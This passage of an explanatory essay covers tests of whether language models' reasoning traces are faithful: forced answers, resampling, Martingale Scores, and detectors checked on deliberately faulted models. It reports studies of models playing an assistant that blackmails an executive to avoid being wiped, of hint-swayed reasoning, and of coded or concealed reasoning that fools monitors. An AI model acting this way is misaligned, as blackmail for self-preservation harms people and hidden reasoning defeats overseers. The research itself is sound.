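The factor of 4 scales the value so that an even split gives the maximum, 1. Seven refusals in eight responses give 4 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.44, and eight in eight give 0. If a fair coin toss decided each response, the average would be 0.875 rather than 1, because eight tosses often split unevenly.

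When the trace was cut after its first 20%, the continuation variance was below 0.2 for every model, and it fell further at later cuts. Ri and colleagues conclude that the models mostly complete the decision that the opening of the trace sets up.

A coin flip is too weak a baseline for some of these models. Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful requests and 94% of the harmless ones. If it had refused at random at its overall rate of about 9%, the expected variance would be only 0.30. For GPT-OSS 20B, which refused more than half of the requests, the same calculation gives 0.85, so its low variance is much stronger evidence.

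A low value also leaves open what happened before the cut. Suppose the officer cuts eight grant traces after the first fifth. Four of them lead to eight recommendations to fund, and the other four to eight recommendations to decline. The continuation variance is zero, but the adviser funds half the time. All eight traces began from the same file, so the words in the first fifth must have made the difference. In general,

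4q̄(1 − q̄) = continuation variance + 4 × (variance of q between traces),

where q̄ is the average of q. In this example the left side is 1 and all of it comes from differences between traces. Only if both terms on the right are small has the writing made little difference from the start.

When Ri and colleagues began every reasoning trace with "Let's think about safety first", Olmo-3-7B's compliance with harmful requests fell from 71% to 31%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 21% to 49%. The sentence made the model more cautious without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Both effects were only about 4 percentage points on GPT-OSS 20B.

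They also compared each model's usual decision with and without a reasoning trace, using 32 responses for each. The usual decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. The changes were not reliably improvements. Three of the models complied more often with all types of request, and GPT-OSS refused all types more often. Forcing the models to reason past where they would have stopped changed little.

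### Changes of stance that leave the decision alone

The early agreement fits what Ri and colleagues found. A probe using the model's activations at the first token of the trace predicted the eventual refusal or compliance with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, while a classifier given only the token did little better than guessing.

But some traces appear to change direction. To test this, the researchers took four traces for each of 500 requests and had three models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. In a check, all three models agreed on 64% of the sentences. When they disagreed, the researchers used the majority label if there was one. Wherever a trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, they cut it before and after the switch and sampled 100 final responses from each cut.

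In a grant trace, the adviser might first criticise the missing accounts and then write that the charity's local support is exceptional. If it funds the charity in 12 of 100 answers when the reasoning is cut just before that sentence, and in 47 of 100 when it is cut just after, the sentence has raised the funding rate by 35 percentage points, consistent with the praise. If the counts are 2 and 3, the adviser has praised the charity without becoming noticeably more likely to fund it.

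Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, contained at least one change of stance. Of these changes, 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect on the final response. About three quarters of the changes came when at least 95 of the 100 responses were already on one side. Of the changes that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% pushed the decision in the direction stated in the text.

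Some real effects are counted as "no significant effect." If a model refuses about half the time before a change of stance, the test can't reliably detect a shift of less than about 14 percentage points with 100 responses on each side. The test also depends on labels that the three models often disagreed about. But neither problem could plausibly be hiding large effects for most of these changes.

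Grant decisions may not behave like refusals, because developers train models specifically to refuse certain requests and harmful requests are often immediately recognisable. The officer can still use the test, since it shows which paragraph of a particular trace shifted the recommendation.

### Removing a reason so that it stays removed

To test whether a stated reason mattered, a researcher might delete the sentence that gives it and let the model continue. But the model may restate the reason. If she deletes "The charity has no audited accounts" and the next paragraph begins "Without audited figures, we cannot be sure", the recommendation will stay the same even if the lack of audited accounts was decisive.

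Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by resampling repeatedly. They regenerate the trace from the place where the sentence stood, check whether its content comes back later, and intervene again if it does. The number of interventions needed before the content stays away is the sentence's resilience. They then compare the outcomes of traces in which the content never returns with the outcomes when the original sentence is present:

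importance = D(outcomes without the content ‖ outcomes with the sentence).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical. For a yes-or-no decision near 50%, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points.

They used this method to study a fictional case in which an AI assistant called Alex reads in a company's email that an executive is about to wipe Alex and is having an affair. Models playing Alex sometimes threaten to expose the affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for every sentence.

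Some traces contained declarations that seemed to state the motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These were the easiest kind of sentence to remove, usually disappearing after one to four interventions, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about his affair, had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the declarations were closer to rationalisations than causes, though they describe this as a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether the models were trying to preserve themselves.

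That caution is justified. The emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt, so the experiment tested only the effect of writing the reason down. Testing the effect of the threat itself would require deleting those emails and rerunning the models. Similarly, removing a sentence about missing accounts from the grant trace doesn't add accounts to the file. If removing the sentence makes no difference but adding accounts does, the adviser responds to the accounts without needing to mention them.

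### Why inserted sentences may do little

Many experiments insert text that the model did not write into its reasoning trace, as Lanham and colleagues did with planted mistakes. Macar and colleagues tested whether such text has the same influence as the model's own. They took traces about blackmail and whistleblowing and inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested other options. These sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from a different trace by the same model. For comparison, they resampled the model at the same point until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning on its own.

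The handwritten sentences mostly had effects near zero when inserted. The resampled ones had larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. Models apparently tend to ignore or quickly correct text that doesn't fit what they were writing. In the blackmail traces, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no effect on the text immediately around them, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones. But the handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as the resampled ones (64.7% compared with 67.4%), so the two seem to have differed mainly in how lasting or strong their effects were.

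An officer who pastes "But perhaps the accounts don't matter" into a trace and sees no change in the recommendation has therefore learned little. She should resample until the adviser generates that idea on its own, then see what it recommends. If the idea never appears in several hundred attempts, that suggests the adviser rarely generates it.

### Influences that build up gradually

Resampling can also locate an influence that the trace never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each, a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then moved the opening sentences of that trace into a prompt with no hint and sampled 100 continuations, repeating this with one more sentence of the trace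 each time.

The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Some rise was inevitable because each trace ended at that answer, but its gradualness suggests that the hint affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "wait" was 30% rarer in traces written with a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and prefer to see it as a real but biased process, not an argument made up for a fixed answer.

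They found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The researchers changed only the name on each résumé. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified tended to push the model towards "no". Remarks that favoured or harmed a candidate appeared at somewhat different rates for Black women and White men. In a statistical model, differences in which remarks appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, but the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

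This study also shows that counting how often a sentence precedes an outcome isn't enough to measure the sentence's effect. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99% of the time, but its own effect was tiny because the earlier text had already determined the outcome.

### Traces that do change the answer

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning on four kinds of task. They report that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of cases, and that the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

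Before counting changes, they removed brief ones. A model that would answer C, then B for one sentence, then C again has probably not changed its mind in any lasting way. Such flips occurred about two or three times per trace on the multiple-choice and numerical questions. The researchers therefore accepted a new answer only once it had lasted for several sentences. The results for Qwen3-4B after this smoothing varied widely:

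| Task | Answer never changed | Share of reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 56.6% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 43.1% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 44.7% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 23.5% | 51.8% |

The paper's title fits the first row much better than the last, since the answer changed at least once on more than three quarters of the mathematics problems. The last column must leave out traces whose answer never changed, because those would count as 100%, so its figure for tool choice rests on only about a dozen traces. On three harder sets of questions, 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after the last change. As with the commitment boundary, the researchers could identify that change only once the trace had ended.

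*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a task in which the model usually decided late in its reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter model played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against opponents with fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the model's last move. The researchers stopped the reasoning after each sentence and measured the probabilities the model gave to each type of opponent and to each move.

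The model's view of its opponent settled at a median of 29% of the way through the trace when the opponent always defected, and 88% when the opponent copied the model's moves. The choice of move reached its final value at a median of 98%. This figure probably overstates how late the decision came, because even a small adjustment near the end counts as a change. In one round described in detail, the probability of defecting rose sharply soon after the middle of the trace and stayed high.

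The reasoning affected the model's moves and could change its conclusion, sometimes for the worse. Against an opponent that always cooperated, the probability of the best move rose from 0.27 before any reasoning to 0.83 at the end. Against the copying opponent, that probability fell from 0.71 to 0.35. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up wrong about the copying opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the trace and then reasoned its way to the wrong answer.

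Sullivan and Koller (2026) provide a further counterexample in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They trained small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, and they report a check confirming that the models used their traces to reach their answers. The models had found these problems difficult before training. The two weakest had answered no more than 2% of them correctly, so they had little chance of knowing the answer before writing the trace.

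Sullivan and Koller also cut traces into tenths and asked other models to guess the answer from each part without seeing the question. This measures what a reader can follow, which may differ from what the model would answer at the same point. For two of the three models, rewarding only correct answers produced traces harder to follow than those of models trained to imitate written solutions. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of reward doesn't limit how far the language of a trace can drift. A trace can therefore shape the answer while a reader sees little sign of it.

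### Reading a flat curve

If the officer's curve stays near 5% from the first cut to the last, then on this file the adviser would have declined at any point. As with an early probe reading, that doesn't show that the file had no influence. To find out, she needs two curves, one for the file without accounts and one for the same file with them. Here are four invented results, giving the funding rate when she forces an answer at the start, middle and end of the trace:

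| Without accounts | With accounts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 6%, 4% | 88%, 87%, 90% | The accounts matter, and the adviser decides before it writes |
| 5%, 6%, 4% | 6%, 5%, 7% | Neither the accounts nor the writing makes much difference |
| 30%, 15%, 5% | 32%, 60%, 88% | The accounts matter, and take effect as the adviser reasons |
| 10%, 7%, 4% | 65%, 30%, 6% | The accounts matter at first, and the reasoning cancels their effect |

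The first row shows post-hoc reasoning, which may be accurate. The second and fourth rows end at almost the same rates, so a test that compared only final recommendations would give similar results for both. In the fourth, however, the adviser starts out willing to fund the charity and then finds reasons not to. We would expect this pattern from motivated reasoning, but an honest adviser could also produce it by noticing a real flaw after a quick first impression. To check which is happening, the officer can read the sentences where the curve falls and test whether the same flaw lowers the rate for a large charity.

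She should plot each trace as well as the average, because opposite changes can cancel out. If half of the traces move from 20% to 80% and the other half from 80% to 20%, the average stays at 50%. Recording only the most likely answer can also miss changes. If the model's chance of declining fell from 98% to 55%, the recorded answer would stay the same, even though one more argument might have reversed the decision.

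The forced answers may also be misleading. A model interrupted mid-thought might decline just because that is the safe choice when an assessment is unfinished. Its curve would then stay low until the final cut, whatever the trace contained. She can test for this by forcing answers on a few files that the adviser nearly always funds when it finishes reasoning. If it declines those too when interrupted, her curves partly measure the effect of the interruption.

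An honest adviser would also produce a flat curve near zero if everything in the file counted against the charity. So she should draw the curve for a mixed file, in which the considerations on each side are close to balanced. If the adviser still declines at every cut, and does the same with a stronger file, it is much more likely to have a fixed conclusion.

### Which models allow the test

To run the full test, the officer must be able to see the actual trace, not a summary of it, and to make the model continue from a trace she has cut short. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can do both. Every study in this section used open-weight models except that of Lanham and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic and used one of its models.

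Whether outsiders can cut and resample a commercial model's reasoning depends on the model and interface. If the company hides the reasoning trace, as OpenAI did with o3-mini, they have nothing to cut. If it shows the trace but doesn't let users write the beginning of the model's turn, they can read the reasoning but can't resume it.

If a service accepts an edited conversation history, she can still run a simpler version of the test. She asks the adviser to write its reasoning in the visible reply, shortens that reply, and asks for a recommendation in the next message. Lanham and colleagues obtained their forced answers in much the same way. This version tests only the visible reasoning. If the model has also reasoned in a hidden trace, it may have reached its conclusion there, and if it reasons again before the forced answer, it can replace whatever she cut. She should turn hidden reasoning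 off where the service allows it, though the result may not apply when it is on.

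## Testing whether changes of opinion are predictable

The officer can use readings from many shortened traces to check whether the adviser's initial rating predicts which way its opinion will move. If the files it first rates at 70% reliably end higher, and those it first rates at 30% reliably end lower, its reasoning seems to strengthen first impressions instead of examining them. She can run this check without knowing which charities were sound.

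### Why an honest reasoner's changes average zero

A reasoner who expects its estimate to rise after the next document has a reason to raise it now. Once it has done so, the rises and falls it still expects must balance:

E[change | prior] = 0,

where the prior is the current estimate and E is the average over everything the reasoner thinks might happen. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

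The adviser described earlier assumes that 90% of sound charities and 10% of unsound ones supply audited accounts. If it gives a charity an 80% probability of being sound, its probability of finding accounts is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Finding them would raise its estimate by 17.3 points to 97.3%, and not finding them would lower it by 49.2 points to 30.8%. The average change is 0.74 × 17.3 − 0.26 × 49.2, which is zero apart from rounding.

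The adviser therefore knows that the estimate will probably rise. Honest changes of mind only have to average zero, so their direction can be predictable, although people often say it can't be.

This average also depends on what the reasoner expects, which may differ from what happens. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, describes a person whose estimate starts at 50%, then rises to 80% a quarter of the time and to 100% the rest of the time. The person may still be following Bayes' rule, even though the estimate never falls. They may have expected, with a probability of about 44%, a third kind of evidence that would have ruled the hypothesis out but never appears. The same could happen to a grant adviser that expected many hopeless applications and didn't know that the foundation's staff had already removed them.

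### A score for a set of traces

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the principle into a measurement. They collected a model's prior and its later change of opinion in many cases, then fitted a straight line:

change = M × prior + constant.

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, should be about zero for an ideal reasoner. A positive score means high estimates tend to rise compared with low ones, which He et al. call belief entrenchment. A negative score means estimates tend to move back towards the middle.

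Suppose the score is 0.10 and the line predicts no change at 50%. An estimate of 80% then becomes 83% on average, and an estimate of 20% becomes 17%. The published scores are for a single reasoning step. If the same slope held for five steps, the distance from 50% would grow by a factor of 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61, and an estimate of 80% would become 98%.

The estimates came from a judge model, GPT-4o, which read each trace and filled in a probability after every step. It was instructed to give its own estimate as an independent observer, based only on the steps so far, although it could see the later ones too. The score therefore measures how the text affects a reader, not the tested model's own estimates. Two people did the same task on about 20 problems each, and their estimates correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. That is good agreement, but it can't rule out errors that all readers of the text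 share.

### Scores on three kinds of question

He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on three sets of questions. In the first, the models forecast real events. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions. In the third, the models decided whether a conference should accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. The researchers ran the models with no system prompt, with a "critical thinking" prompt telling the model to question its prior opinion, or with a one-sided prompt telling it to argue only for its existing belief.

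This gave 54 setups with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 51 had positive scores:

| Questions | Published average | Range across setups |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 0.002 to 0.090 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | −0.149 to 0.103 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 0.050 to 0.146 |

The average for paper review appears to have been calculated without the minus signs. With them, the scores average 0.057. All three negative scores came from paper review under the one-sided prompt, which should have produced the most entrenchment, so telling a model to entrench itself doesn't always raise the score. Perhaps the first one-sided step had already pushed the judge's estimate so high that it had little room to rise.

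The critical-thinking prompt made little difference. The published average scores were 0.072 with it, 0.075 with no prompt and 0.082 with the one-sided prompt, and the uncertainty in each was larger than the differences between them. In forecasting, having two copies of a model argue opposite sides seemed to help more than the prompt did, since 12 of 18 scores were slightly negative and none differed significantly from zero. But in paper review, every debate score was positive, and one reached 0.25.

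On the forecasting questions, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero also made worse predictions. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. For step-by-step reasoning, the Brier score was slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04.

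He and colleagues describe this link as causal, but their evidence is a correlation between setups. They controlled for the model, the prompt and the reasoning method, yet a general tendency to exaggerate could still raise both scores. They didn't establish the same link for paper review, and they attribute this to noisy acceptance decisions.

### How hedging and misreading distort the score

A cautious opening can produce a positive score even when the model's opinion never changes. He and colleagues don't work through this case, but we can do so with simple algebra. Suppose the adviser's true estimate differs from 50% by d. Its hedged opening conveys a difference of only 0.8d, and its frank ending conveys the full d. The apparent change is 0.2d, so

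M = 0.2d / 0.8d = 0.25.

For example, if the adviser's true estimates for two charities are 90% and 20%, it first states 82% and 26% and ends by stating 90% and 20%. Both opinions seem to have strengthened, although the true estimates haven't changed. If the adviser became franker at a steady rate over five steps, the score would be 1.25^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.046 per step, which is above the published average for forecasting. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that some models hedge less in their explanations than in their traces, which suggests that this could happen.

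The officer can avoid this problem by measuring the opening opinion from forced answers. She cuts the trace after its first step, samples 100 recommendations, and uses the share that recommend funding as the measure. That share doesn't depend on how confident the text sounds.

Random errors in reading the prior have the opposite effect. If the judge happens to read an opening as too favourable, its next reading will probably be lower, and the adviser will seem to have backed down. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that an ideal reasoner would then score

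M = −(variance of the errors) / (variance of the true priors + variance of the errors).

If the standard deviation is 20 points for the true priors and 10 points for the errors, the formula gives −0.01 / 0.05 = −0.20. Errors of this size would make an adviser with a true slope of 0.25 appear to have a slope of zero. The formula assumes that the errors in successive readings are independent. A judge that reads a whole trace at once may make similar errors at every step, and these would mostly cancel out when the researcher calculates the change.

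Akke and colleagues correct for independent errors by using the estimate from one step earlier:

corrected M = Cov(change, earlier estimate) / Cov(prior, earlier estimate),

where Cov is covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The error in the earlier reading affects neither the prior nor the change, so it doesn't bias the result. For a simulated ideal reasoner, the ordinary score was −0.035 and the corrected one 0.002, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correction can't remove the effect of hedged openings, because hedging of this kind is a consistent pattern and not random error.

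They then applied the corrected score to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that repeatedly chose chemistry and biology experiments and received the results. The scores were negative, which means the models overreacted to new data. This doesn't contradict the findings of He and colleagues, whose models received no new evidence between reasoning steps. A grant adviser might change its opinion too little while thinking about a file, then too much when the charity sends another document.

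### What a score of zero can miss

If an adviser settles every recommendation before it writes and never changes it, its Martingale Score is zero, so even a completely rigid adviser would pass the test. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), a study of how models update their predictions, calls the martingale property a necessary condition for Bayesian learning, which means a reasoner can satisfy it without learning properly from the evidence.

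The score also misses a drift that is the same for every file. If the adviser became 15 points less favourable to every charity as it reasoned, the constant in the fitted line would absorb the whole effect and the slope would be zero, so the officer should also check the average change.

She can also test whether anything else known at the start predicts the change, since an ideal reasoner would already have included it in the first estimate. Suppose the adviser's average estimate falls from 52% to 37% for small charities but rises from 54% to 55% for large ones. The charity's size then predicts how the estimate will change. Swapping the names on the same files would help her tell whether the adviser is searching harder for faults in small charities or noticing real faults.

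### Strong and weak first opinions

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, examined whether the strength of a model's first opinion affects its reasoning. They gave multiple-choice questions to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They defined the first opinion as the probabilities a model gave the options without reasoning, and measured its strength by entropy, which is low when most of the probability is on one option. On their scale, an even split between two options has an entropy of 1, and a 95% to 5% split has about 0.29.

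The main analysis examined Mistral 7B on commonsense questions. When the model's first opinion was strong, its reasoning traces were shorter, gave more space to supporting one answer and less to rejecting the others, and more often supported the original choice. Reasoning seldom corrected a confident wrong answer. When the first opinion was weak, the final answer changed more often and depended more on the quality of the reasoning.

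Keeping a strong opinion isn't necessarily bias. The honest adviser that started at 5% was right to keep declining even after seeing audited accounts. But Mistral was highly confident on many of the commonsense questions and got only 71% right without reasoning and 69% with it, so it was probably overconfident on some of them.

Wan and colleagues also gave Mistral and OLMo 2 7B each other's reasoning on questions where it supported a different answer from the one the model receiving it had first favoured. When a model's first opinion was weak, it adopted the new answer in 57% to 83% of cases, depending on the models and questions. Models with strong first opinions still did so in 38% to 51% of cases.

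*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, found statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, though extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B.

### Why one trace is not enough

Suppose the adviser rates a charity at 80%, discusses its accounts and ends at 97%. An entrenched adviser might do this, but the honest adviser described above would also do it 74% of the time. We could distinguish the two only over many files, because the honest adviser would also sometimes lower its rating sharply.

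Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare two measures that can be calculated from a single record of changing probabilities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. For a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Such a reasoner starting at 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25, so their movement can't average more than 0.25.

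A total movement above 2.69 from this starting point would be strong evidence against rational updating. An adviser that went from 50% to 90% and then swung four times between 90% and 10% would reach 2.72. But Augenblick and Rabin show that no single record can fail the test by moving too little, because the reasoner may have received no useful evidence, so one trace could not show that an adviser changes its mind too little.

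To estimate the slope, the officer needs a reasonably large set of files. If the priors have a standard deviation of 25 points and the changes scatter around the line by 15 points, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × 0.15 / (0.25 × √n),

where n is the number of files. With 50 files the margin is 0.17, so she couldn't distinguish a score of 0.10 from zero. With 200 files it is 0.08, and she could. Fifty traces split into four related steps each wouldn't give her the same precision.

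## What outputs alone cannot settle

The officer's tests so far rely on text the adviser wrote. She might hope to learn from it whether the accounts affect the recommendation, whether the adviser settled on declining before writing its reasoning, and whether a preference for declining shaped that reasoning.

She can tell from outputs alone whether the accounts affect the recommendation, at least for files like the ones she tested. She only has to compare funding rates.

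Cutting traces short gives her some evidence of whether the adviser had already settled on declining. When Cox and colleagues replaced each trace with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models could give most of their answers without the reasoning, but they may not have settled those answers before writing it. Someone who knows by heart that 7 × 8 is 56 can also work it out by adding eights. If we stop them from adding, they will still say 56, so we learn that they don't need to add, but we still don't know whether they usually do.

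### The argument from equal outputs

It is hardest to learn from outputs whether a preference shaped the reasoning. Imagine two advisers that decline most small charities. The mistaken adviser has learned, wrongly, that small charities usually fail, and it weighs every file fairly in the light of that belief. The biased adviser has no such belief, but it searches each small charity's file for objections until it has enough to decline. The argument that outputs can't tell them apart has three premises:

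1. An output test records only how often a model writes each text after a given prompt or partial trace.
2. Two models can write every text equally often and still produce those texts by different internal processes.
3. A preference for the outcome can shape one of these processes and not the other.

If all three are true, two models could get the same result on every output test even if a preference shaped only one model's reasoning.

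Tests of outputs record only what a model writes, almost by definition. It is also hard to deny that different internal processes can produce the same outputs, since two programs can sort a list by different methods and always return the same list. Two language models are very unlikely to match on every possible prompt, but they only have to match on the prompts the tester tries.

A critic could reject the premise about preferences by defining a preference as only a disposition to behave in certain ways. Models with the same outputs would then have the same preferences, and swapping the names on two files would test for a preference directly. But this definition doesn't distinguish bias from a mistaken belief that leads to the same recommendations, and that difference matters to a charity that accuses the adviser of bias.

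The argument rules out proof, but the officer can still have evidence from the adviser's training rather than from what it wrote. If she knows that the developers rewarded the adviser for rejecting small charities, much as Howe and Carroll rewarded their models for one kind of choice, bias becomes the more likely explanation.

Access to a model's activations doesn't guarantee an answer either. In one experiment from *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, a 14-billion-parameter model often switched to a wrong answer when the prompt claimed that an expert endorsed it. A monitor correctly separated changed from unchanged answers in all 22 test cases, though it could have done so from the final answers alone. Seven attempts to find a specific place in the model that controlled the effect failed. The researchers conclude that a university could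 use this monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but shouldn't show students the model's reasoning trace as an account of how it reached its answer.

### When the effect of the condition is all that matters

A charity deciding whether to pay for an audit needs to know what would change the adviser's recommendation, not why the adviser declines. If the mistaken and biased advisers gave the same outputs on every possible file, the difference between them would never harm an applicant.

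There is also some evidence that reasoning can stay useful for monitoring when it becomes less faithful. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained to reason more briefly. Their reasoning traces mostly became less faithful, largely because the final outputs became less consistent, but monitors could still use the traces about as well as before.

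The reply is weaker for files unlike those the officer has tested. Suppose she adds a reliable report showing that small charities in the region survive as often as large ones. The mistaken adviser should now recommend many more small charities, while the biased adviser should find other objections to them. If the adviser recommended funding a strong small charity in 4 of 50 runs before the report and does so in 38 after it, a mistaken belief is the better explanation. If the number rises only to 6, bias is more likely, though an adviser might also hold a mistaken belief too firmly for one report to change it.

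So asking about preferences helps even someone who cares only about recommendations choose which new files to try. The officer should also hold some kinds of application back from her first tests and use them later as a check. If accounts raise the funding rate by 70 percentage points for requests under £20,000 but by only 3 points for requests over £100,000, advice based on the smaller requests would mislead applicants making the larger ones.

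### Checking detectors on models with known faults

If outputs can't reveal whether a model has a fault, researchers can still estimate how often a detector is wrong by deliberately giving a model a particular fault and checking whether the detector finds it. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 3 7B Think, an open reasoning model, in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*. They used three kinds of puzzle, such as counting the swaps needed to make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. A different small model had solved fewer than 20% of these puzzles without written reasoning and more than 90% with it.

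They trained copies of OLMo to show three different faults, using 5,000 examples of each puzzle:

- The post-hoc copy received the correct answer in the prompt and wrote reasoning that led to it.
- The coded copy wrote its reasoning with numbers and key words replaced according to a fixed codebook.
- The internalised copy wrote reasoning about an unrelated problem, then gave the right answer to the original one.

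To detect post-hoc reasoning, they compared the probability of the model's answer after its trace, p₁, with the probability of the same answer when they told the model not to reason, p₀:

necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) / (−log p₁ − log p₀).

If p₁ is 0.90 and p₀ is 0.02, the necessity is 0.95, so the answer depended on the trace. If the two probabilities are equal, the necessity is zero. The formula can exaggerate small differences when both probabilities are close to 1. For example, if p₁ is 0.99 and p₀ is 0.95, the necessity is 0.67, even though the model would almost always give the same answer without the trace.

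Two similar scores measured the effect of paraphrasing the trace and of replacing it with an irrelevant one. Each score moved in the expected direction for the fault it was meant to detect. As training went on, the post-hoc copy's necessity fell compared with that of a copy trained on ordinary reasoning. Paraphrasing hurt the coded copy, though on one puzzle this effect weakened later in training.

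However, the test of post-hoc reasoning was too easy. The post-hoc copy still had the correct answer in its prompt when the researchers told it not to reason, so it only had to repeat a number it had just read. A grant adviser with a fixed conclusion has no such answer in its file. Liu and colleagues compared average scores over many questions, so the officer can't learn from their results how often the test would wrongly flag a single trace. She would also need the probabilities of the model's answers, which a service may not provide.

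Angdembay and colleagues found that a related score matched human judgement poorly. The score measures how much the probability of the answer changes when each reasoning step is removed in turn. A larger change is supposed to mean that the trace is more faithful. But among traces with correct answers, those that experts considered faithful averaged 0.23, while those they considered post-hoc averaged 0.41. Overall, the score had an AUC of 0.349, which is worse than guessing.

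Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, whereas an argument built around a fixed answer may fail without it. This is plausible, but the experts also judged from the text and could have been wrong.

### Reasoning written to reach a given answer

Researchers can also create post-hoc reasoning by giving a model an answer and asking for a justification. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write two sets of reasoning traces for 935 mathematics problems. They gave the model only the problem for the first set, and for the second they also gave it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that reached it. They kept only traces that ended in the correct answer.

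The answer appeared in the first fifth of 47.4% of the traces written to justify it and 26.6% of the traces written without access to it. An early answer is a poor warning sign, because a reader who relied on it would miss more than half of the justifications and wrongly suspect more than a quarter of the other traces.

The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set. On a standard mathematics test, the copy trained on ordinary reasoning scored 95.1% and the copy trained on justifications scored 78.9%. When other prompts showed the answer but didn't ask the model to argue towards it, the loss was only about 1 percentage point. This supports distinguishing between knowing an answer early and aiming the reasoning at it.

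The copy trained on justifications also stated answers early more often in its traces, although nobody showed it the answers. Lee and colleagues note that developers already train on answer-guided reasoning when a model can't solve a problem unaided. Models could therefore develop a habit of justifying answers without anyone intending it.

Asking a model to hide the answer can make detection harder. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a model to reason towards a given answer without revealing it until the end. The traces then shared fewer distinctive words with the answer, but seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word by more than before. A monitor that looked for leaked answers would have rated these traces as better. Peng and colleagues compare the model to a person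 trying not to think of something, who has to keep it in mind to avoid it. The measurements fit that comparison but don't show that the model works the same way.

### How closely trained faults resemble natural ones

A detector that works on faults created in a laboratory may fail on those that arise in ordinary use. Angdembay and colleagues asked seven models either to solve problems or to justify correct answers they had been given, and a probe could distinguish the two kinds of trace in every model. But when they applied the Llama 3.1 8B probe to wrong answers with expert-labelled reasoning, its average AUC was 0.43, no better than guessing.

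Probes trained on answers that had changed after a hint did somewhat better, with an average AUC of 0.62 for Llama. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probes' success depended on which questions the training examples came from. Hints therefore seem to produce a fault closer to the one experts notice, but the labels are noisy because some answers might have changed anyway. Llama solved 59% of the problems in its hint group on a second attempt without the hint.

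The training method can also affect how easy a fault is to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules when deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. These models had become worse at conversation, and their reasoning was easy to distinguish from that of the original model. One gave no explanation when asked for its reasons, because it had learned to answer only yes or no.

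Wang and colleagues trained new versions with the same rules but a different method, which damaged the models less. The logit lens became better at revealing the hidden rules in the versions whose general knowledge and conversation improved most. Other experiments have found that narrow training can leave obvious marks in a model's activations, which would make detection too easy. Laboratory error rates could therefore be too high or too low. These experiments tested methods that look inside models, but damaged models may also mislead people who read their text.

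### How rare faults produce false alarms

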